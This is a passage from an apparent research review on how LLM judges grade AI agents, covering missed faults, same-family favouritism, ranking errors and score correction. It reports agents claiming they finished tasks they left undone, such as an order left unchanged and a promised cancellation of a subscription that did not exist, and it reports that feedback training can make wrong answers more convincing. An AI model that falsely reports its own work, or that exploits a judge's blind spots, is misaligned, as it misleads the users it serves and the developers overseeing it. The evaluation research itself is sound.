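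A judge that cannot distinguish faulty runs from clean ones can also appear to have different error rates for different agents. The reply-only judge accepted between 24% and 66% of these faulty runs, depending on the kind of fault. If one agent mostly made the kind accepted least often and another mostly made the kind accepted most often, a researcher might wrongly conclude that the second agent's failures were more convincing. The gap would come entirely from the requests in which the faults occurred, since the judge saw neither agent's faults. Comparing each faulty run with its clean original removes this effect, much as Li's within-task contrast removes differences in the mix of tasks.

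Mohammadi also varied the judge's instructions separately from what it saw. The judge needed to see the steps to detect faults that left the reply unchanged, but its instructions also affected how fully it used them. When it saw every step but was told to assess only the reply, it flagged these faulty runs 69 percentage points more often than clean ones. When it was told to check each step, the difference was 100 points.

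The exact figures apply only to one simulated support desk and one small model. When Mohammadi reran the reply-only judge on newer software with the same prompt, it flagged only 20% to 26% of the faults with unchanged replies, and its discrimination was still zero. A second model, with 8 billion parameters, flagged 397 of the 400 runs, so its near-perfect detection rate was also meaningless.

Constructed faults may also be easier to catch than natural ones. Mohammadi had the 14-billion-parameter model act as the agent in 60 runs, and a rule-based check found faults in 13 of them, all early stops. A rerun of the step judge caught six of the 13, compared with 44 of 50 constructed early stops. In the seven it missed, the agent had looked up the order, stopped, and written a reply that sounded like a resolution. This result is tentative because it rests on only 13 cases and the same model acted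 as both agent and judge.

### An agent made worse on purpose

In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a customer-service agent on τ²-bench in 12 configurations with the same prompt and tools. Three used normal settings, and five added more randomness or mild limits. The four degraded configurations damaged the agent's ability to finish its work, most of them by cutting its messages short or ending the run after a few steps. A company could make any of these changes by mistake.

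Three kinds of rater scored the conversations. A language-model judge read everything, including the tool calls and the customer's goal, and assessed whether the agent had followed policy and resolved the task. A second language model played an ordinary shopper who saw only the messages and rated how the conversation felt. Three people did the same for a sample of 150 conversations. The table shows the average ratings from all three kinds of rater on a scale from 0 to 1.

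| Configurations | True success rate | Judge with full record | Simulated shopper | Human panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Mildly changed | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Degraded | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.39 |

The agent almost stopped succeeding, yet the shopper's ratings fell by only 0.09 and the panel's by 0.08. The panel's averages are rough because it rated only about a dozen conversations per configuration. Ratings from the judge with the full record fell more, by 0.33. A rating isn't a success rate, so that drop can't be compared exactly with the drop in actual success. But a developer who relied on satisfaction ratings would barely have seen that the agent had almost stopped succeeding.

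The most striking case is the configuration that stopped the agent after a few steps. The agent never completed a task, but the panel gave this configuration an average of 4.64 out of 7 and the standard one 4.15. Each message in these conversations was polite and useful, but the run ended before the agent had done what the customer wanted. The judge with the full record gave the early-stopping configuration 2.70 and the standard one 4.08.

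By contrast, most natural failures end normally. When Bodhwani and colleagues ran 25 ordinary agents, 96.5% of the 1,485 failed conversations did. In one, a customer asked the agent to change all the t-shirts in their pending orders to a purple v-neck. The agent made 12 of the 13 required tool calls correctly, left one order unchanged, and reported that it had completed the changes. Both the simulated shopper and the judge with the full record gave it 7 out of 7. Seeing the tool calls didn't help the judge, because it would have had to notice that one was missing.

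### Which failures look plausible

The t-shirt conversation resembles some of the errors Lù and colleagues found in GPT-4o judges on web tasks. In the four kinds they describe, the agent misreads the page, falsely reports that an action worked, leaves out part of the instruction, or uses the wrong action at the end. The cereal that an agent put in the cart but never bought is an example of a missed instruction, and the judge's explanation stated that the agent had purchased it.

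When an agent misreads a page, the judge can repeat its error. In one example, a user asked for the product in the second row and second column, but the agent opened the second product in the first row and wrote that it was the right one. The judge couldn't see the screenshots and accepted the agent's description. Lù and colleagues give selected examples without counts, so their analysis can't show which kind of error is most common or whether some agents make more of the kinds that convince judges.

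A judge that sees everything can also miss errors at the end of a correct run. Mohammadi's step judge caught only nine of the 50 invented promises. It flagged one of the four promises, an apology with a voucher, all eight times, but caught the other three only once in 42 runs. In one run, the agent told the customer that it had cancelled a subscription, although the record showed no subscription. The judge found each of the six steps correct and passed the run with 92% confidence. In most of its misses, the judge discussed the reply, but it rarely checked it against the record.

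Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that a coffee brand in Singapore uses to take food and drink orders. They compared the agent's built-in automatic check with a thorough human review of test conversations. In one batch, the check caught two of the nine recurring problems that people found. In another, of 100 conversations, it caught none of the 23 defects that people confirmed.

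Problems visible in a single message, such as an invented statistic or a reply in the wrong language, were the easiest to catch. The check rarely caught problems that required comparing messages, such as an item that appeared in the cart without the customer asking for it. It caught almost none that depended on the whole conversation. In one such test, the customer asks the price of a coffee, asks two questions about caffeine, and then says "just confirm my order". To grade the agent's response, a judge has to remember what the agent proposed several messages earlier.

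The catch rate was low mainly because the check didn't act on the problems it noticed. In a set of 220 conversations, the language model behind the check wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, and 114 of those notes described problems with the cart or with order confirmation. The model's scoring form had categories only for intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it recorded 113 of the 114 under brand voice. The check ignored these scores when deciding whether a conversation passed, and failed one only when the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule.

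A developer could therefore fix much of the problem by adding categories and connecting them to the final decision. For the same reason, the check's low catch rates reveal less than they seem to about what language models can perceive. Zhang and colleagues gave only broad ratings of how well the check caught each type of problem, from "medium" to almost none. They also deliberately included many conversations that test the agent's memory of earlier messages, so ordinary traffic would probably contain a larger share of the easier problems.

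If the pattern holds elsewhere, a judge would be more lenient toward an agent that writes clean individual messages but loses track of the order than toward one that makes obvious mistakes in a single message. None of these studies measures that difference between agents. Zhang and colleagues examined only one agent, and a program produced the faults in Mohammadi's study.

### Human evaluators and training on feedback

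The concern that failures can become more convincing predates agent judges. Researchers often train language models on human feedback, rewarding the answers that people rate highly. Li cites Wen and colleagues (2025), who found that such training can make human evaluators more likely to accept the model's wrong answers. Earlier, Gao and colleagues (2023) trained models against a fixed automatic scorer and found that the scores kept rising even after true quality began to fall.

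Li sees a parallel in comparing versions of an agent, because each release changes the work the same judge has to assess, even if nobody trained the agent to satisfy that judge. Companies sometimes check a judge by having it regrade a fixed set of old, labelled runs. This would detect a change in the judge, but not whether the new agent's failures are harder to spot.

Later work with human raters supports part of the concern. Bodhwani and colleagues' panel was satisfied with 40 of its 150 conversations, but the agent had failed the task in 23 of those 40, or 57.5%. The failure rate across all 150 was 57.3%, so the panel's satisfaction was almost useless for predicting success. In a separate set of mathematics tutoring sessions, people rated 31 conversations at least 8 out of 10, and 12 of these contained a wrong answer. In one, the tutor's working implied 330, but it answered 165 and received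 10 out of 10.

The panel was asked to rate how the service felt, not to check the outcome, and never saw the tool calls, so its ratings don't show whether people can recognise a failed task. The results do show the risk of using satisfaction as a training target or a release test. Bodhwani and colleagues warn that tuning an agent to such a score could raise the score without making the agent more successful, though they didn't train an agent to test this.

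## Judges grading agents built on their own model family

A developer who builds an agent on one company's model may choose a judge from the same company. Models from one company often share training data and methods, and sometimes a base model, so researchers call them a model *family*. If a judge grades agents built on its own family differently, its error rates depend on which company's model runs the agent.

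Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* that leading models tended to prefer their own summaries to other models' and could often tell which were theirs. When the researchers trained models to change how well they recognised their own text, the preference changed correspondingly. But there is no single correct summary of a text, so a model that prefers its own isn't necessarily making an error.

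### Familiar text and shared blind spots

A language model assigns a probability to each word it reads, and text by a related model tends to get higher probabilities. If a judge rates high-probability text as better work, it will accept more runs by agents from its own family, whether or not those runs succeeded. This raises its false acceptance rate and lowers its false rejection rate on those runs.

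Related models may also make the same mistakes. If an agent misreads an issue because of a gap in its training, a judge with the same gap may misread it too and pass the run. Shared gaps mainly raise false acceptance, especially on tasks the judge would have failed itself. They can also lower false rejection if the judge compares the agent's work with the solution it would have chosen.

Familiarity and shared blind spots affect scores differently. If familiarity raises the acceptance rates for successful and failed runs by five points each, the agent's score goes up by five points whatever its true success rate. If shared blind spots raise only the false acceptance rate, by ten points, they add three points to the score of an agent that solves 70% of its tasks and seven points to the score of one that solves 30%. Rewriting a run in another style could make it less familiar, but it would not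 remove a misunderstanding that the judge and agent share.

### Accepting the family's wrong answers

Researchers can measure false acceptance directly on problems with known answers. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, had 21 models from four families solve problems in mathematics, logic and factual knowledge, then judge their own and one another's solutions. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or their own family, and slightly less likely to accept wrong solutions from other families.

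The researchers also measured how similar two models' solutions were. Judges accepted more wrong solutions from models whose solutions resembled their own, even when the two models came from different families. This result fits both explanations, since similar solutions can share both wording and mistakes.

*Verification Mirage* (2026) isolates false acceptance by showing judges only wrong answers to medical questions about images. Six models judged their own errors and one another's without being told which model had written them. All six accepted their own errors more often, even after the researchers adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were.

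A judge may miss more errors in its own model's answers without favouring that model. Its own wrong answers are all to questions it got wrong, while other models' wrong answers include some to questions it can answer, and it is more likely to notice those errors. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) raises a similar objection to many tests of self-preference. It proposes comparing how often a judge favours its own wrong answer with how often it favours a wrong answer from another model of similar ability.

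### Separating favouritism from quality

A judge may also rate models from its own family highly because their work is better. To allow for this, researchers can compare the judge's scores with trusted "gold" scores for the same answers, as *Beyond the Surface* (2025) does, or check whether judges from other families rate the same work equally highly.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this second check can change the result. Judges from four families of open models compared pairs of answers to 194 chat prompts. The table shows how often judges preferred a family's answers, counting ties as half.

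| Family | Own-family judge, this family's answers | Own-family judge, other families' answers | Other judges, this family's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 46.0% | 54.4% |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 50.1% | 42.1% |

The Qwen and Yi judges each favoured their own family by 7.6 points more than the other judges did. Without that comparison, the Qwen judge seems to favour Qwen by 16 points and the Yi judge seems neutral, because the other judges also rated Qwen's answers highly and Yi's poorly. Across all four families, the difference from other judges ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points, and it persisted when the researchers controlled for human ratings of the answers.

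Familiarity may explain much of a judge's preference for its own family's answers. On average, a judge assigned about twice as high a probability to each token (a word or part of one) in its own family's answers as in other families'. When Awuni and colleagues accounted for this, the estimated family effect shrank by 61%. They don't claim that familiarity causes 61% of the effect, because something else could make an answer both more predictable to the judge and better in the judge's view.

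Other studies find little or no preference after similar controls. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), an apparent self-preference disappeared once the analysis controlled for quality and excluded two judges that barely distinguished good work from bad. In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) tested four models on revisions that could be checked against explicit instructions and found little or no self-preference.

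The preference can also differ between judges in the same family. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) compared five judges with human votes on 4,000 pairs of chatbot answers. Relative to the voters, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite favoured their own developer's models by 13 to 19 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 disfavoured Anthropic's models by 14 points. GPT-6 Luna showed no clear preference for OpenAI's models but strongly favoured Anthropic's. These gaps aren't error rates, because the votes record what people liked.

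Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, estimate how much GPT-4 favours its own model family on MT-Bench. Their statistical model gives same-family answers a bonus of 0.411 on the log-odds scale, which would raise a 50% chance of winning to 60%. They report no margin of error for this estimate. If GPT-4 supplied all the verdicts, favouritism also can't be distinguished from OpenAI's models being better, because either would make those models win more often.

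Correcting for the judge's biases raised the estimated ability of provider-affiliated models most. This is hard to reconcile with favouritism, because removing an unfair bonus should lower the estimate. Other corrections in the model, such as the one for answer order, may explain the increase. MT-Bench consists of chat answers without a verified outcome, so the estimate doesn't directly measure how often judges falsely accept agents' runs.

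### Two judges on the same conversations

Bodhwani and colleagues provide the clearest estimate for agents. They had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 score the same customer-service conversations from 1 to 7. The conversations came from 25 agent configurations, six of them built on Claude models.

Subtracting GPT-5.5's average score for each agent from Opus's should largely cancel out the agent's quality, since both judges read the same conversations. The next step is to average these differences separately for the Claude agents and for all the others. Subtracting the second average from the first removes Opus's general leniency and leaves the *difference-in-differences*, which Bodhwani and colleagues report as 0.75 points. Since Opus scored agents about 0.8 points higher overall, this implies an average difference of roughly 1.4 points for Claude agents and 0.6 for the rest. The same calculation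 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 as judges gave a difference-in-differences of 0.67.

The two judges still ranked the 25 agents in nearly the same order. But a bonus of this size could lift an agent over a fixed pass mark, so Bodhwani and colleagues advise setting such marks with a judge from another family.

The design only partly controls for whether the agent succeeded. Both judges scored the same conversations, but the published result combines successes and failures. Opus may have given extra points to failed Claude conversations, or it may have correctly credited successful ones that GPT-5.5 marked down.

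The mix of outcomes could also explain some of the gap without favouritism. The Claude agents succeeded in about 78% of their conversations and the other agents in about 51%. If Opus's extra generosity were one point greater for successes than for failures, whichever agent produced them, that would account for about 0.27 of the 0.75 points. The difference would have to be almost three points to account for the full gap, so the mix of outcomes probably isn't the whole explanation.

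The calculation also doesn't show which judge is responsible. The Claude agents ranked 1st, 2nd, 4th, 5th, 10th and 11th by true success rate. Opus ranked them between 4th and 11th, and GPT-5.5 between 8th and 13th, so both judges ranked them lower, on average, than their success rates would. Opus gave its top three places to OpenAI's agents, while GPT-5.5 ranked two Qwen agents with success rates below 60% ahead of every Claude agent.

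The 0.75 points could therefore reflect GPT-5.5 scoring Claude harshly as much as Opus scoring it generously. The judges also scored service quality and compliance with policy, so their rankings needn't match success exactly. Bodhwani and colleagues give no margin of error for the estimate, and the six Claude agents use only three different models.

### Same-family judges when the outcome is known

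Li tested same-family judging on AgentRewardBench with the within-task contrast. Of 14 same-family contrasts, three had 95% intervals that excluded zero.

A Claude 3.7 judge that saw screenshots accepted Claude's failures 5.7 points more often than other agents' failures, close to the average of 5.0 points across all 15 evaluators. The Llama judge accepted its own family's failures 7.9 points less often, close to the average of 6.7 points less. Both judges treated their own family much as other judges did, so these differences mostly reflect how convincing the two agents' failures were, rather than favouritism.

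The third contrast is the most likely to reflect a real preference. A Qwen judge that saw screenshots accepted Qwen's successes 10.8 percentage points more often than other agents' successes (95% interval 2.0 to 20.2). But across 14 tests, chance alone would produce an average of about 0.7 intervals that exclude zero, so one such result is weak evidence.

The customer-service runs on τ-bench show why an outside judge is needed. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted Claude 3.5 Sonnet's failures 22.8 points more often than GPT-4o's on the same tasks. The gap was 19.3 points for GPT-5 mini, even though GPT-4o is from GPT-5 mini's own family, and 16.6 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Opus's gap was therefore only 3.5 points larger than GPT-5 mini's and 6.2 points larger than Gemini's.

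GPT-6 Sol, the other OpenAI judge, instead favoured GPT-4o, probably largely because Sonnet kept breaking the turn-taking rule. With only two agents, Li can't separate the effect of model family from that of capability, since Sonnet is both the Claude agent and the more successful one.

### Mistakes shared across families

Comparing a judge with an outside judge can miss errors they share. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that two models are more likely to make the same mistakes if they share a developer or base architecture, and also if both are accurate. A strong judge may therefore make the same mistakes as a strong agent from another company. That could contribute to the capability gradient, although nobody has tested this on agents' runs.

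Using judges from several companies doesn't make their errors independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. By the usual formula for correlated measurements, ten such judges provide as much information as about 3.5 independent ones (10/(1 + 9 × 0.21)). *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors even between language-model judges and decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of automatic judge.

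On SWE-bench, the Google judge and both OpenAI judges were all more lenient toward the stronger agents' failures. Family preference can't easily explain this gradient, because it would make judges from different companies lenient toward different agents. Researchers could use Li's coding data to test family preference more sharply, by checking whether the OpenAI judges are more lenient than the Google judge toward failed patches by GPT agents in particular.

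On current evidence, family membership probably explains only a small part of the differences in false acceptance rates. Where outcomes were known and other judges read the same runs, same-family judges' rates were about one to six points above or below those of the other judges. A single judge's rates for two agents can differ by 20 points or more. These estimates come from only a few agents and judges. A preference of a few points could still decide a comparison between two agents of nearly equal ability.

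## How often judged rankings differ from reference rankings

Developers use judges mainly to rank agents and to decide whether a new version is better. The judged ranking can differ from the reference ranking even if the judge has the same error rates for every agent, because random mistakes can swap two agents whose success rates are close. Equal error rates also narrow the gap between the agents' judged success rates, which makes swaps more likely. To find out how much disagreement unequal error rates add, researchers have to compare the observed disagreements with those a judge with equal error rates would produce.

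### Twenty-five customer-service agents

Bodhwani and colleagues tested a common way to choose between agents. One language model plays the customer, a judge rates each conversation from 1 to 7, and the developer releases the agent with the higher average. They applied it to their 25 agent configurations from six providers, whose true success rates on τ²-bench's retail and airline tasks ranged from 28% to 87%.

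The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, ranked the agents in nearly the same order as their true success rates, with a rank correlation of 0.94. Three other judges reached 0.84 to 0.94. But Opus often misordered agents with similar success rates. The 25 agents form 298 pairs, excluding two exact ties. Opus ranked the less successful agent higher in 2 of the 211 pairs at least ten points apart (0.9%) and in 27 of the 87 closer pairs (31%). Among pairs less than five points apart, it did so 45% of the time.

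A perfect judge would have made none of these errors, since the ratings and the success rates came from the same conversations, but a judge with the same error rates for every agent would still have made many of them. Suppose a judge accepts 85% of every agent's successes and 25% of every agent's failures, and its mistakes are independent. Two agents each attempt the 164 tasks in the two domains and succeed on about three-quarters of them.

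| Gap between the agents' success rates | Chance that the judge prefers the less successful agent |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 39% |
| 5 points | 24% |
| 10 points | 8% |
| 20 points | 0.2% |

If the gaps in the close pairs were spread evenly between zero and ten points, this judge would get about 25% of them wrong. The real judge gave ratings rather than pass-or-fail verdicts, so this estimate is rough. Still, the observed 31% has a 95% interval from 11.6% to 50.0%, so near-ties and ordinary inaccuracy could explain most or all of those errors.

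The reference order is also uncertain. Most of the stronger agents' success rates have a standard error of about three points, so the difference between two of them has a margin of error of roughly eight points. An agent that did slightly worse on these tasks may do better on the next set, so choosing it isn't necessarily a mistake.

Averaging the four judges' ratings didn't help, and 27 of the 87 close pairs were still in the wrong order. The judges must therefore have shared many errors, but shared errors needn't depend on the agent. A few misleading conversations can cause all four judges to make errors, and which agent produced those conversations may be chance. The only thing that helped was ignoring rating differences small enough to be noise, which left some pairs unranked. When Bodhwani and colleagues did this, the error rate fell to 14.8%, but the judge ranked fewer than half of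 the close pairs.

The published ranks contain some evidence that the judges' errors differ between agents. GPT-5.5 and Opus both gave the top three places to OpenAI's agents, though the two GPT-5.4 configurations ranked seventh and ninth by true success rate. In about a dozen of its 29 misordered pairs, Opus placed an OpenAI agent above a more successful agent from another company, and it never placed an OpenAI agent below a less successful one. Random error would be unlikely to favour one company so consistently. But OpenAI had only three agents, two of them built on the same model, and the judges also rated service quality, on which those agents may have done well.

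Shrinkage probably contributed to the weaker result on airline tasks, where Opus's rank correlation was 0.80, compared with 0.95 in retail. The agents' true success rates were about equally spread in the two domains, but the average ratings from another judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, spanned 2.0 points in airline and 4.6 in retail. The airline domain also has fewer than half as many tasks, so chance can affect its results more.

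### Twenty upgrades of coding agents

Li's study of SWE-bench is closer to a real release decision, because each of its 20 pairs consists of successive releases in one product line, such as agents running GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. Twelve pairs differ in the model, and the rest differ in the amount of reasoning, the scaffold or the model variant. For each pair, Li calculated the change in success rate with a 95% interval, once from the repositories' tests and once from each judge's verdicts. Li counted an upgrade as established if the whole interval was above zero. The tests established nine improvements and no declines, and left 11 pairs undecided.

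The judges' rankings of all 35 agents had a *Kendall correlation* of 0.71 to 0.79 with the test-based ranking. This measure is the share of pairs of agents that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The judges therefore reversed roughly 10% to 15% of all pairs.

Three judges and 20 upgrades give 60 judged comparisons. To see what equal error rates across agents would look like, Li again shuffled each judge's verdicts among patches with the same issue and test result, so that the verdicts no longer depended on the agent.

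| Share of the 60 comparisons | Observed | Simulated judge with equal error |
|---|---|---|
| Detectable contribution from unequal error | 53.3% | 1.1% |
| Estimated change has the wrong sign | 18.3% | 21.2% |
| Decision differs from the tests' decision | 18.3% | 32.7% |

Unequal error was common, contributing detectably in 32 comparisons. It didn't give the difference between versions the wrong sign more often than equal error would have, and it was associated with fewer wrong decisions. Eleven decisions differed from those based on the tests. Eight declared an upgrade that the tests couldn't establish and three missed an established improvement, but no judge confidently preferred the worse version.

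The change from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 is one of the unsupported upgrades. All three judges found an improvement of 10 to 16 points. The tests showed 4.0 points, with an interval from −1.2 to +8.9, so the true change could be zero. Shrinkage can't explain the difference, because it makes gains look smaller. On these version pairs the judges' median Youden index ranged from 0.19 to 0.38, so with equal error rates a four-point gain would have looked like about one point. The remaining 9 to 15 points came from mistakes that favoured the newer agent. Chance may have contributed to these mistakes, since all three judges read the same patches.

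In another pair, a new scaffold and more reasoning effort changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate by −0.4 points (interval −5.2 to +4.4). The estimated gain was 8.0 points with GPT-5 mini as the judge and 9.6 points with GPT-6 Sol, and both intervals were above zero.

The upgrades in these eight results may still have helped. In six of them the tests' estimate was positive, and more tasks might confirm an improvement. The judges' error was to express more confidence than the test results supported. The exact counts also depend somewhat on which patches are included. When Li left out empty patches, the number of differing decisions rose from 11 to 13.

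### Why unequal error led to fewer wrong decisions

A judge that is equally lenient toward every agent would miss many real improvements on SWE-bench, because its errors make them look much smaller. Replacing Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3 Pro raised the success rate from 54.8% to 72.0%. A judge with a Youden index of 0.3 and the same error rates for both models would measure that 17-point gain as about five points, which is near the smallest gain detectable with 250 issues.

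The real judges failed to confirm an established improvement in only three of 27 cases (nine upgrades, each scored by three judges). They accepted more failures from stronger agents, and the newer version was usually stronger. Averaged over the 60 comparisons, unequal error added 6.8 points to the measured gain and shrinkage removed about 4.0, so the judges overstated the gain from an upgrade by 2.8 points.

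So the two distortions partly cancelled. The same leniency that kept real improvements visible also produced most of the unsupported upgrades. This leniency helps only when the version whose failures look more convincing is also the better one. Because none of the 20 pairs had an established decline, Li's data can't be used to estimate how often these judges would approve a new version that is clearly worse but fails more convincingly. Judges can confidently reverse a ranking, as GPT-6 Sol did when it preferred the less successful agent in the customer-service comparison on τ-bench.

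Combining the three judges did little to improve the coding comparisons because all three were biased in the same direction. The majority verdict still led to a different decision than the tests did in three of the 20 pairs, and unequal error rates had a detectable effect in 11 pairs.

### Close rivals on web and coding leaderboards

On AgentRewardBench, 15 evaluators comparing four agents in pairs produce 90 comparisons. In Li's analysis, only four of these put the agents in the wrong order, fewer than a judge with the same error rate for every agent would produce. Three came from GPT-4o mini judges that ranked GPT-4o above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The experts' labels put Claude ahead by only 1.7 points, a gap small enough for a few random mistakes to reverse. The fourth, in which the benchmarks' official rules reversed Qwen and GPT-4o, is harder to attribute to chance because the experts found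 a gap of nine points.

The evaluators' decisions differed from the experts' in 29 of the 90 comparisons on this benchmark. In 27 of those, the experts' labels established a difference that the evaluator's verdicts did not, and in the other two the reverse was true. A judge with equal error across agents would have differed from the experts in about half of all comparisons. Unequal error had a detectable effect in ten comparisons, eight of them involving Llama. It mostly widened the gap between Llama, the weakest agent, and the others, which again offset some of the shrinkage.

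A small change in the ranking can still change which agent comes first. Huang's analysis of the experts' labels on all 1,302 runs found that Claude succeeded in 33.9% of its runs and GPT-4o in 32.8%. A GPT-4o mini judge swapped the two, putting GPT-4o first, but their success rates by the experts' labels differ by only 1.1 percentage points.

Close rivals are just as hard to separate when no language model does the grading. Huang took the top ten of 134 submissions to SWE-bench Verified, gave each code repository equal weight, and compared all 45 pairs using the test results. Huang counted a pair as unresolved if the interval for the score difference included zero or the difference was below two points, and 39 pairs were unresolved. After an adjustment for multiple comparisons, the intervals didn't establish an order for any pair. A judge could therefore rearrange much of this top ten without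 contradicting any order the tests had established.

### Changing the judge

A developer without reference labels might check a ranking by repeating it with another judge. Three benchmarks of agents report such checks, and in each the broad order mostly stayed the same. In *ARE-bench* (2026), which tests research agents, the rankings from three judges had correlations of 0.93 to 0.96, and the changes were mainly between agents ranked next to each other. One of these judges, Qwen, was more lenient than another, DeepSeek. On 9,874 checklist items, Qwen passed 648 that DeepSeek failed and failed only 67 that DeepSeek passed. Such a difference doesn't change the order if it affects every agent equally.

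*EnterpriseClawBench* (2026), a benchmark of workplace tasks, found most of the instability in the middle of the ranking, and more for visual work than for text. In *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (2026), DeepSeek and GPT-5.1 graded the reasoning of eight models. Their rankings correlated at 0.92 on tasks about Reddit posts, but only 0.68 on Wikipedia tasks and 0.62 on shopping tasks. These are the better results of two attempts, and each domain had only 20 tasks, so chance could explain much of the disagreement. The shopping tasks also required a choice between options such as a refund and a ban, which two competent judges might weigh differently.

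Judges can agree with each other and still be wrong. Han and Kim could check for this because their 4,000 pairs of chatbot answers came with human votes, which gave a ranking of nine systems. Two of the five judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, had a Kendall correlation of 0.89 with that ranking, which means they reversed two of the 36 pairs of systems. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had a correlation of 0.67, or six reversed pairs. GPT-6 Luna had a correlation of 0.17, or 15 reversed pairs.

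Every judge's correlation was within the range that randomly placed disagreements would produce, but nine systems are too few to tell random error from systematic error. The judges' preferences are better evidence of the cause. The voters put three Anthropic models in the last three places, and Luna favored Anthropic's models by 24.5 points. A preference that large would move those models up the ranking however many answers Luna read. Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, so another setting might have given a different result.

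Repeating a comparison with a second judge mainly helped catch Luna's mistakes. Human votes established a winner in 23 pairs of systems. Haiku and Flash-Lite each picked the right winner in 22 pairs and were wrong about the same one, so comparing them would not have exposed the error. Requiring Luna to agree with either of them left only eight pairs with a conclusion. The human votes were on chat answers, so they don't show how often changing the judge would reorder agents ranked by completed tasks.

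Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, separated the uncertainty caused by an inconsistent judge from that caused by a limited number of prompts, using chat leaderboards of ten models. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded every answer ten times under identical settings. Six of the nine pairs of adjacent models were too close to rank reliably on one benchmark, and four were on another. Both counts stayed the same with a simulated judge that never changed its verdict, so the limited number of prompts caused most of the uncertainty.

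Some judges were also inconsistent. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 regraded the same answers on the first benchmark, the set of models in its top three differed in more than half of the pairs of runs. Different judges agreed on the broad order and disagreed mainly about the middle ranks, where the models were closest.

### Two rank changes with different causes

Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-as-a-Judge*, compared three coding agents, MetaGPT, GPT-Pilot and OpenHands, on 55 AI development tasks with 365 requirements. Three people agreed on which requirements each agent had met. An ordinary language-model judge then graded the same work, with or without a record of how the agent had produced it. The researchers also built an agent judge that can search the project's files for evidence.

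| Grader | MetaGPT | GPT-Pilot | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human consensus | 22.1% | 44.8% | 42.9% |
| Ordinary judge, no record | 19.4% | 12.6% | 11.5% |
| Ordinary judge, with record | 28.7% | 38.8% | 43.2% |
| Agent judge, no record | 25.4% | 53.0% | 42.6% |
| Agent judge, with record | 23.5% | 46.4% | 43.4% |

Without the record, the ordinary judge ranked MetaGPT first. People had ranked it last, more than 20 points behind both rivals, so a near-tie can't explain the change. Uniform shrinkage of the scores can't explain it either, because that would have kept the order. The judge's agreement with the human consensus was 84% for MetaGPT, 65% for GPT-Pilot and 60% for OpenHands. Combined with the scores in the table, these figures imply that the judge rejected about 42% of the requirements MetaGPT had met, 75% of those GPT-Pilot had met and 83% of those OpenHands had met.

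One possible reason is that the judge had more material to search. MetaGPT saved an average of 11 lines of code per task, GPT-Pilot 273 and OpenHands 97. Zhuge and colleagues attribute the agent judge's better results to its ability to find the relevant files. That judge ranked the agents in the same order as the human judges, with and without the record. But Zhuge and colleagues didn't vary the amount of code independently, so the explanation is a guess.

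When given the record, the ordinary judge again ranked MetaGPT last but reversed the order of GPT-Pilot and OpenHands. Chance is enough to explain the reversal. The human consensus separated the two by only 1.9 points, or about seven requirements, and pairs of human graders had disagreed on roughly 10% to 30% of verdicts before their discussion.

Both reversals also depend on the scoring rule. All four judge set-ups reproduce the human order if a requirement counts only when the agent has also met the requirements it builds on. Under that rule, however, the human scores for GPT-Pilot and OpenHands differ by only 0.3 points, so ranking those two correctly is weak evidence of a good judge.

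### What a high rank correlation guarantees

A high rank correlation shows that the judged order is broadly right, but it is very little evidence that adjacent agents are in the right order. If a judge ranks 25 agents and swaps first with second, third with fourth, and so on, leaving only the last in place, half of all adjacent comparisons are wrong. The Spearman correlation, the measure Bodhwani and colleagues used, is still 0.99, because it depends on the squared distance each agent moves, and moves of one place barely lower it.

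The correlation only loosely limits how far any agent can be from its true place. With 25 agents, the correlation can be 0.94 even if one agent is ranked 12 places too high or too low, as long as the others stay in the same relative order. A judge with a strong bias toward a single agent could therefore have the same correlation as a judge that only misorders nearly tied agents.

The correlation between judged and reference rankings also depends on which agents are ranked. Including some very weak and some very strong agents raises it, because almost any judge can tell them apart. The four judges with correlations of 0.84 to 0.94 on all 25 customer-service agents had correlations of only 0.25 to 0.51 on the 11 most successful, and none of the lower correlations was statistically distinguishable from zero. A developer choosing between two leading agents needs to know how the judge errs on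 those two, and how many tasks it would take to separate them even with perfect labels.

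## Why one correction factor does not repair the ranking, and what auditing each agent achieves

A developer who knows how often a judge errs can try to subtract the errors from its scores. The usual method comes from medical screening, where Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978. It turns around the formula for the judged score, q = FPR + J·p, to recover the true success rate:

p = (q − FPR) / J

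*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes this correction for language-model judges. The developer needs a *calibration set*, a sample in which each item has both a human label and a judge's verdict. The developer uses it to estimate the judge's error rates, then uses those estimates to correct the judged score on a larger, unlabelled set.

The correction is sound for an agent if the error rates come from that agent's own runs. Measuring the rates once and reusing them for every agent saves on labels, which are expensive, but it can't repair a wrong ranking and can make the measured gap between two agents much less accurate.

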